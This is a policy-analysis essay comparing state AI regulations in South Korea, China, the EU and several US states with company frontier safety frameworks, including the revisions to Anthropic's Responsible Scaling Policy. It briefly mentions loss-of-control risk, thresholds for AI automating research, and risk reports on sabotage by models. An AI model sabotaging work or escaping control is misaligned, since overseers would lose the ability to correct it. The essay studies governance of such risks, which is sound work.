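Fines under the act can reach 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the ministry promised not to impose any for a year. It can still inspect companies and order corrections. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the ministry deliberately narrowed the law's reach, partly by setting the computing threshold so high. The ministry also had an American precedent for the number, so it may have been borrowing, being lenient or both. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) quotes divided reactions to the draft decree, from civil society groups who called the regulation "virtually non-existent" and industry voices who said it would make Korean AI less competitive.

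Much of the detail on Article 32 comes from non-binding guidelines. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes four layers: the act, the decree, ministerial notices and, at the bottom, guidelines. In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice that would make the method of complying with Article 32 binding.

In *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), BSA, a software trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, asked the South Korean government to wait before finalizing its draft notice on AI safety duties. BSA pointed out that a study group it belongs to had been reviewing the act since March and might still change the computing threshold or decide that the duties apply to models rather than whole systems. If it did, companies would have prepared for rules that did not last.

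BSA's most substantial objection concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 95 per cent of the threshold and a customer adds another 5 per cent by fine-tuning it. If the modified model also meets the other two conditions, the customer takes on every duty under Article 32, including assessing risks from the original training, even though it may know almost nothing about that training. The original developer has none of these duties. BSA proposed that each company answer only for the risks it creates and can control.

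BSA also warned that if developers had to report every risk that materialised, however minor, they might look for fewer risks. It wanted the duty limited to deaths, serious injuries and major losses, and the first deadline extended beyond 24 hours. California normally allows 15 days and requires a report within 24 hours only when death or serious injury is imminent. BSA has an obvious interest in lighter duties, but its point about fine-tuning could still be right.

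The political mood in South Korea does not favour a stricter law. In September 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected calls to slow AI development, saying the country was in no position to do so. Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026) also reports that the ministry was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and had an internal target of January 2027. Companies had asked the ministry only about ten times whether a system counted as high-impact.

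### Three Chinese texts

China has no general AI law. Of the three Chinese documents that most resemble company frameworks, only one is a state text.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which is directed by the country's internet regulator. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The framework has no legal force, but it guides the committee's work on standards. It covers risks in the technology itself, risks from its use and, since version 2.0, wider effects on society. It lists loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction alongside fraud, bias and disinformation.

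Version 2.0 proposes grading risk by the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. In a company framework, a dangerous capability can trigger a safeguard by itself, but here capability is one of three factors. The same model might be low risk in a video game and high risk in a power station. The Chinese scheme therefore combines capability with older categories of product regulation, as predicted. It names a threshold step but does not specify which capabilities move a system from one grade to the next. Some safeguards are specific enough to act on, such as keeping sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training sets. The framework also recommends ways to cut off a system in an extreme situation, but does not tie them to a test result.

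TC260 does set hard thresholds in some cases. Under requirements it issued in February 2024, which have since become a national standard, providers of public chatbots must test them with questions they should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent. Officials consider these results when they decide whether a service may open to the public. The state therefore sets the pass mark and can prevent a release, which goes further than any other rule in this comparison. But the tests mainly cover forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, and they grew out of Chinese regulation of online speech, so they are not evidence of transfer from the developers.

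In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers signed industry commitments from an alliance of AI companies. The commitments are formally private, but the alliance has close ties to a research institute under the industry ministry. The signatories promised safety teams, testing and "realistic safety risk baselines", but did not say what the baselines were or what would happen if a model exceeded one.

The closest Chinese equivalent to a company framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, released in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It uses test results to place a model in a green, yellow or red zone, divided by the yellow and red lines described earlier. It calls for stronger safeguards and closer control before deployment of a model in the yellow zone, and for suspending development or deployment of one in the red zone. The laboratory applied the scheme to a range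 of recent models and reported that none had crossed a red line. The framework is a complete emulation because all four steps have working content and depend on one another. Although the laboratory has government backing, the framework isn't state policy, and no developer has to follow it.

TC260 published version 2.0 about seven weeks after this framework came out. That version did not adopt the coloured zones or the rule on suspension, though its drafters may have had little time to change the text.

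### The European code and the American states

The EU's AI Act is brief about frontier models. CSIS counts four duties for developers whose models pose systemic risk: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating risks, reporting incidents, and cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025. The details are in the safety and security chapter of a code of practice published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and others. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the act, but Meta refused to sign. Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), the announcement of a Korean guide to the code, notes that developers who don't use the code may find it harder to prove compliance.

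METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) makes it easy to compare the code with the template. METR wrote it as a sample for developers, drawing mainly on the code but also on California's law and METR's own list of common elements. The imaginary company in the sample defines the risk tiers that the code requires, tests its models with state-of-the-art elicitation methods, sets safeguards for each tier, and continues development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. It carries out the full assessment before release and, for its most capable model, normally repeats it every six months.

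The code thus contains the whole core sequence, but it is a hybrid because it adds concerns from EU law. Its four main risks are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider fundamental rights. In METR's example, a model reaches a cyber tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. Another developer could propose four hours or 40, but would have to justify its choice to the EU's AI Office.

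The American states began with a more demanding bill, California's SB 1047, which would have placed duties on developers, operators of large computing clusters and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers have had to publish frameworks since January 2026, although CSIS gives the law's starting date as January 2027. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois had approved a bill, SB 315, by June 2026, when CSIS completed its comparison.

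Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, the mitigations it applies after testing for them, its security for unreleased weights, its use of outside evaluators and its internal governance. The developer must also consider its test results and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model, but the law doesn't say what the decision should be. SB 53 is a partial emulation because it has substantive provisions for the first three steps but only mentions the halt. New York's final text follows SB 53 closely, though it requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit.

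| Text | Who issued it, and its force | Threshold | Evaluation | Safeguard | Halt | Degree of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 32 with decree and guidelines | State; binding duty, mostly advisory details | Named | Working content | Working content | Absent | Hybrid of EU and US rules, indirect link to the template |
| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | State standards committee; advisory | Named | Named | Working content | Named | Inspiration at most |
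| China, industry commitments | Industry alliance; voluntary | Named | Named | Named | Absent | Inspiration at most |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Non-state; voluntary | Working content | Working content | Working content | Working content | Complete emulation |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Experts working for the EU; voluntary way to meet binding duties | Working content | Working content | Working content | Working content | Hybrid |
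| California, New York and Illinois | States; binding once in effect | Working content | Working content | Working content | Named | Partial emulation |

Only two of the documents contain a full halt condition, and both are voluntary, although the EU code is backed by a binding law.

### Making companies keep their own promises

California's law requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The duty to comply makes the developer's own commitments legally binding. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked little more than embarrassment. In California it now risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

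A halt condition can become enforceable in this way even though the law does not require one. Suppose company A promises not to release a model that helps novices make a biological weapon until its safeguards pass a specified test, while company B promises only to "consider" a delay. Both then release such a model with untested safeguards. The danger is the same, but company A has broken the law and company B probably has not. The more precise a company's promise, the easier it is for the state to prove a violation.

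Companies therefore have a reason to write vaguer frameworks. They can also change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Zhu found that most changes to frameworks were already weakening or removing commitments before these laws could have had much effect. Having to publish changes may discourage companies from deleting commitments when doing so would be embarrassing, but it does not prevent them from doing so. The EU code gives officials more control because developers must show the AI Office that their tiers are measurable and their acceptance of risk is justified.

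In South Korea, developers instead send their documents to the ministry, and their duties under Article 32 do not depend on a published promise. The ministry can ask for corrections even if a developer fully followed its own plan. But the public can't compare the plan with the company's conduct, which anyone in California can do.

All three systems set the amount of computing power at which the law applies but, like the Seoul commitments, let the developer set the risk threshold. Legislators have good reasons not to set the risk threshold themselves, since experts disagree about it and a statute takes far longer to amend than a company policy.

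### Learning from the companies or yielding to them

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the most demanding versions had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". The bills also grew more alike over time. CSIS suspects that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once California had settled on a text that companies could accept, New York moved towards it. Several provisions were dropped in the process.

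| Provision | Where legislators proposed it | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down completely | California's SB 1047 | Vetoed with the bill, and absent from the newer bills |
| Duty not to deploy a model whose risk is too high | An early version of New York's RAISE Act | Removed before signing |
| Mandatory evaluation or audit by outsiders | RAISE, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 | Removed from RAISE and SB 53, kept in Illinois |
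| Protection for whistleblowers | RAISE and SB 53 | Removed from RAISE, kept in SB 53 |
| A way to bring in smaller but dangerous developers | An early version of SB 53 | Dropped |

One explanation is that legislators learned from the only examples available. Nobody had regulated catastrophic risks from AI models before, but officials could read and compare the companies' frameworks. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. Such learning partly explains why SB 53 was lighter than SB 1047. In his veto message, Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", which is different from objecting that it asked too much of companies.

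Some legal provisions also go beyond the template. METR's nine elements don't include reporting incidents to a state agency or protecting employees who expose dangers. The computing threshold came from a president rather than a company. CSIS describes the result as coevolution, in which the same academics, campaigners and firms took part in one process after another. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then led a group drafting the EU code, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both the code and Newsom's report. CSIS therefore doubts that the EU exported its rules to the American states.

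The other explanation is that companies shaped the laws to suit themselves. CSIS reports fierce opposition to mandatory outside evaluation in New York. It thinks legislators probably dropped the ban on deploying high-risk models because industry opposed it and they worried it was too prescriptive. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Model Transparency Framework as a recommendation to legislators while the main state bills were under discussion. The framework left out security measures, which every other text in the comparison included.

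The best evidence for company influence is that the state laws adopted the practices of publishing frameworks and assessing risk but omitted the condition for halting deployment. Most company frameworks had such a condition, as did the Seoul commitments, so legislators who were simply learning from industry practice would have found it and had good reason to keep it. A company may accept a halt condition when it decides for itself whether the condition applies, but resist the same condition when a court could decide. Legislators may also have had their own doubts about writing a ban that depends on a term as uncertain as "unreasonable risk".

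Illinois fits this account less neatly because its audit requirement survived, although at least one large developer, OpenAI, was asking for annual audits in federal law in June 2026. OpenAI's proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is the clearest example of a company supplying policy text. It asks Congress to base a federal law on those of California, New York and Illinois, which would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". Company frameworks had shaped the state laws, and OpenAI now presented those laws as a consensus on which the national government should build.

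The blueprint would require audits, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and security for model weights. Once the federal testing centre, CAISI, had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend mitigations but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. This would add a government test to the core sequence but leave the company to decide whether to halt.

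In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary written for the Institute for Security and Technology about the blueprint, Khan (2026) identifies a similar limit in the audits. A developer would write its own framework, report on it and decide what to withhold from the public. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed the framework, not whether the report was complete or the omissions justified. Khan also warns that Congress could override the state laws long before CAISI had the methods to replace them.

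The blueprint shows that OpenAI tried to influence federal law, but not that it succeeded. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft Great American AI Act two days after the blueprint appeared, too soon to have based the bill on it. CSIS traces the bill's section on frontier AI to the same elements as the state laws. The bill would also suspend state rules on AI development for three years. The bill and the blueprint may resemble each other because both drew on SB 53, or because OpenAI and the legislators had earlier contact.

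The companies also do not all want the same law. Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. If Congress followed it, a developer's proposal would bring into American law the halt that state legislators had dropped.

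## Whether close reproduction makes good policy

Restoring the halt condition to American law would bring that law closer to the company frameworks, but would not necessarily improve it. Fidelity measures how much of the developer template a government text contains. Whether a policy succeeds depends on its effects, such as whether developers release fewer dangerous models without safeguards, and on the burdens it imposes. A faithful copy can reproduce the original's mistakes, and a government that takes only one idea from a framework may happen to take the best one.

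Deciding not to adopt a foreign policy can also be sound. Henderson, in *Theorizing Negative Cases of Policy Transfer and Diffusion through Policy Learning*, gives three reasons why a government might consider a policy from elsewhere and not adopt it. Officials may fail to learn enough about it, lack the means to apply the lesson, or conclude that the policy is bad. A government that rejects a policy for the last reason has made good use of foreign evidence, though it would have the lowest possible score for fidelity. But Henderson requires substantial evidence that officials treated the policy as a real option. The Japanese and Australian guidance, which has no capability thresholds, gives no sign that officials considered and rejected them.

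### Three routes to failure

In 2000 Dolowitz and Marsh described three ways a transfer can lead to policy failure. In an uninformed transfer, the borrower knows too little about the original policy and how it works. In an incomplete transfer, the borrower leaves out parts that were crucial to the original's success. In an inappropriate transfer, the borrower pays too little attention to differences between the two settings, so the policy fits local conditions badly.

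One of Dolowitz and Marsh's examples is British child support, which borrowed from the United States. Wolman (2009) recounts in *Policy Transfer* that the American programme was a response to a growing number of single parents and was meant to help draw single mothers back into work. It pursued fathers who had fallen behind on payments or paid nothing. The British government mainly wanted to cut public spending, so it pursued the fathers whose full payments would save the state the most. Dolowitz and Marsh attributed the British scheme's problems to this difference in aims.

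Rules on frontier AI are too new for anyone to call them failures, so two of the three AI examples here are hypothetical and the third is only a possible failure.

An example of uninformed transfer would be a ministry turning Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause into a flat rule without noticing the footnote. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The ministry would believe it had copied a rule that a company already followed, but it would have missed the problem of what to do when someone else ignores the rule, which the footnote addressed.

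California's SB 53 may be an incomplete transfer, because it has substantive provisions for every step of the core sequence except the halt. Whether the halt was crucial will depend on how developers behave without it.

An inappropriate transfer could happen if a country with no frontier developer copied the whole template into law, including the conditions for pausing a training run. No local company would meet those conditions, and hospitals and banks that use foreign models would get no help in choosing or checking a product. The five countries that govern by guidance avoided this mistake by writing for businesses that deploy AI.

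### Explaining failure or renaming it

James and Lodge objected that these three categories restate the failure instead of explaining it. Every borrower knows less than the originator, leaves something out and works in a different setting, even when the policy succeeds. When a policy fails, a researcher can always point to a missing fact, a missing part or a local difference and call it crucial. The categories can't be wrong, and so explain very little, because they fit every failure and nobody applies them to the successes.

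Henderson's distinction between learning a lesson and using it makes the categories a little clearer. Only uninformed transfer is a fault in learning. A well-informed government may still produce an incomplete transfer if an industry lobby removes the part that officials knew they needed. But answering the objection still requires evidence that doesn't depend on knowing how the policy turned out.

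In California's case, that would mean explaining now why the halt condition is crucial. The argument would be that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes release a model before its safeguards are ready, and that only a duty to stop can prevent this. The next step would be to define failure without mentioning transfer, for example as the release of a model above its developer's own threshold before the promised safeguards have passed their tests. Drafting records could show whether legislators understood what they were leaving out. Finally, the obvious comparison is the EU code, which kept the halt condition. If such releases were equally common under both sets of rules, the halt condition was not crucial.

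This comparison would be hard to make, because the same companies serve both markets. A developer that delays a model to satisfy the EU's AI Office may delay it everywhere, and California's policy would then look successful because of a European rule.

### What officials could know in 2023

The British government's decision in October 2023 did not meet Rose's condition that a programme must already be effective somewhere. Wolman gives a general warning that a programme may attract attention because it is new, long before anyone knows its results, and that what passes for an evaluation is often the opinion of the people who run it.

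In *Policy Transfer as a Form of Prospective Policy Evaluation*, Mossberger and Wolman treat borrowing as an attempt to assess a policy's effect before putting it in place. Their tests, as Wolman summarises them, cover awareness, assessment and application. Awareness concerns whether officials know about several examples in enough detail. Assessment concerns whether they face the same problem, whether the policy worked, and whether the setting differs in ways that matter. Application concerns whether the knowledge shaped the decision. The table applies these tests to the British document and to a legislature drafting a law three years later.

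| Test | Britain, October 2023 | A legislature in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Close contact with the people who devised the approach, but only one published company framework | Twelve company frameworks in METR's comparison, and laws in South Korea, the EU and California |
| Assessment: problem and aims | Partly the same: Anthropic aimed to prevent catastrophes, while Britain also covered fraud and bias | Depends on whether the country has a frontier developer |
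| Assessment: success | No results | Some results, mostly reported by the companies themselves |
| Assessment: setting | The government could advise companies but had no power to stop them, and it presented the text as a menu | Officials can compare advice, binding duties and enforceable company promises |
| Application | All four steps of the core sequence appear in the text | American state legislators knew of the halt condition and left it out |

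Britain did fairly well compared with other borrowers. In the 17 case studies that Mossberger and Wolman reviewed, governments usually understood how the foreign programme worked, but most had looked at only one country or state. British officials studying American welfare-to-work schemes, for instance, concentrated on Wisconsin, although they could have learned about some of the drawbacks from Utah and Oregon. When asked how councils assessed what they heard about one another's projects, an official from an English local government association answered, "Badly. The view is, if it works there it must work here."

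The weak point in 2023 was the independence of the advice the British government received. Wolman advises borrowers to discount the views of a policy's designers and strong advocates, and to look for neutral experts who know both settings. The government had consulted the people who devised the approach, and it would have struggled to find neutral experts because hardly anyone else knew the subject well.

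A defender of the British decision could reply that Rose's condition is too strict for a new danger. If every government waited for a proven programme, none could go first, and proof that a safeguard against catastrophe works may arrive only after a disaster or a near miss. Voluntary guidance was an easy way to try the idea, and the government could withdraw it without much trouble. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes that officials were acting on an argument rather than drawing a lesson. It is also much weaker for a binding law, where a mistake would do more harm.

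Later adopters may overestimate how much the evidence has improved. Wolman notes that governments often treat the number of earlier adopters as a sign that a policy works. Adoption by twelve companies does not show that the idea has been tested, and Williams and Freund report that many of them modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The halt condition is especially hard to judge by its record, because observers cannot distinguish a sincere promise to stop from an empty one until a model reaches the threshold.

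### The first results

The earliest detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which reviewed its first year of compliance in October 2024. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some tests did not use basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic did not design the tests to establish the promised sixfold safety buffer, because its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. The company judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk.

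Anthropic then dropped the sixfold figure in the second version of its policy. It also allowed up to six months between rounds of testing instead of three, because the shorter interval had led staff to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. If the British document had copied Anthropic more closely, it would have included two figures that the company abandoned within 13 months, so in this respect the looser version stayed current for longer.

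Thresholds proved difficult to apply as well. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced its policy, dropping this threshold and keeping only a higher one for AI research. A sceptic could say that the company raised the threshold as its models approached it. In Anthropic's favour, it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its newer models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published such a report for Opus 4.6.

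There is some evidence that the frameworks changed behaviour. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the earlier versions as a successful "forcing function", meaning that a public requirement made the company finish difficult safety work. The clearest result is its third-level protections, which include automated filters for dangerous requests and tighter security. Anthropic has built these protections and promises to maintain them. The claim that it would have built them later or less well without the policy is the company's own, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

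### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest measures, including protection of model weights against some of the best-resourced attackers, are now recommendations to the industry. The table shows how the promise to stop changed.

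| Version | What Anthropic promised | When the promise did not apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause training or delay deployment if the required safeguards were missing | An extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | A competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
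| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors at that level can make such a case and its own protections are weaker than theirs | Any other situation |

"Highly capable" is a demanding term because it covers only models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. The promise also does not cover cases where some competitors are careful and at least one is not, which may be the most likely situation. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate.

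Anthropic mainly argues that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. A government should therefore read Version 3.0 as a forecast of how a lone pause would turn out, not as evidence that one was tried and failed.

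Another argument in its defence is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A law that copied the design and left testing to the developer would create the same incentive, perhaps a stronger one, because the developer would also face a penalty. Testing by a state institute with access to the models would reduce the problem.

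The blogger thezvi accused Anthropic of breaking promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, also reacted negatively at first. They worried that the change made the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They changed their minds on closer study, partly because the earlier exceptions meant the pledge had always been conditional, and partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. In their view, openness about limits is better than a promise the company would break.

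They also valued Anthropic's addition of a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months that covers some models used only inside the company. But the goals are not binding, Anthropic grades its own progress, and version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a highly capable model's public report omits important information. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

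In the same year, however, OpenAI kept thresholds that can require a stop, and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading developer can stop, at least for a while, despite competition. The decision is weaker evidence that thresholds work, because OpenAI gave a broader reason than a crossed threshold. A company can also pause without a pledge, as Anthropic clarified. To credit the framework, an outsider would need evidence that a test result came before the decision and that the written rule, rather than public pressure or a manager's judgement, led to it.

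### When the original changes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, four revisions after the February rewrite. Unless a government that copied an earlier version has updated its text, its rules can now be stricter than Anthropic's current policy.

Some government-backed texts are now stricter on paper than Anthropic's own policy. The British advice on pausing was originally softer than Anthropic's promise to pause. It is still only advice, but it applies whatever competitors do, while Anthropic's promise no longer does. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed in 2024, also contain no exception for a company whose rivals press ahead. When the EU code appeared in July 2025, both the code and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, then in force, contained the whole core sequence. The code's halt condition is much broader than the one in version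 3.0 of the policy.

Which version of a company's policy to compare with a rule therefore depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know what officials borrowed should use the version available while they were drafting, and one who wants to know whether the rule demands more than the company would do anyway should use the current version. The rule adds little except enforcement while the company's policy matches it, but if the company drops a safeguard, the rule may be the only thing that still requires it.

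The requirements of California's law could weaken after such a retreat, because the law enforces each developer's own text. But Anthropic keeps its legal duties in separate compliance documents, which the February rewrite did not automatically change. The company now has a voluntary policy and a legal one, and anyone comparing it with a government has to choose between them. The direction of borrowing may also have reversed, with Anthropic now drawing on government rules. Williams and Freund observe that the new risk reports contain broadly the information required by SB 53 and the EU code, both of which predate version 3.0.

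Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge is also a reason for governments to keep a halt condition. A company that stops alone may lose ground to its competitors, whereas a law can stop all the developers it covers at once. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties judged the safety arguments of every frontier developer. The halt may therefore suit a government better than it suited Anthropic, although a country that acts alone may still lose ground to foreign developers.

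A statute that fixed the three-month testing interval and the sixfold buffer in 2023 would have preserved two rules that did not work well in practice. Writing the duty to stop into law would have kept a safeguard that Anthropic later withdrew for competitive reasons. Legislators who borrow from a framework therefore have good reason to put the duty in the statute and leave the test methods to a text that officials can revise quickly.
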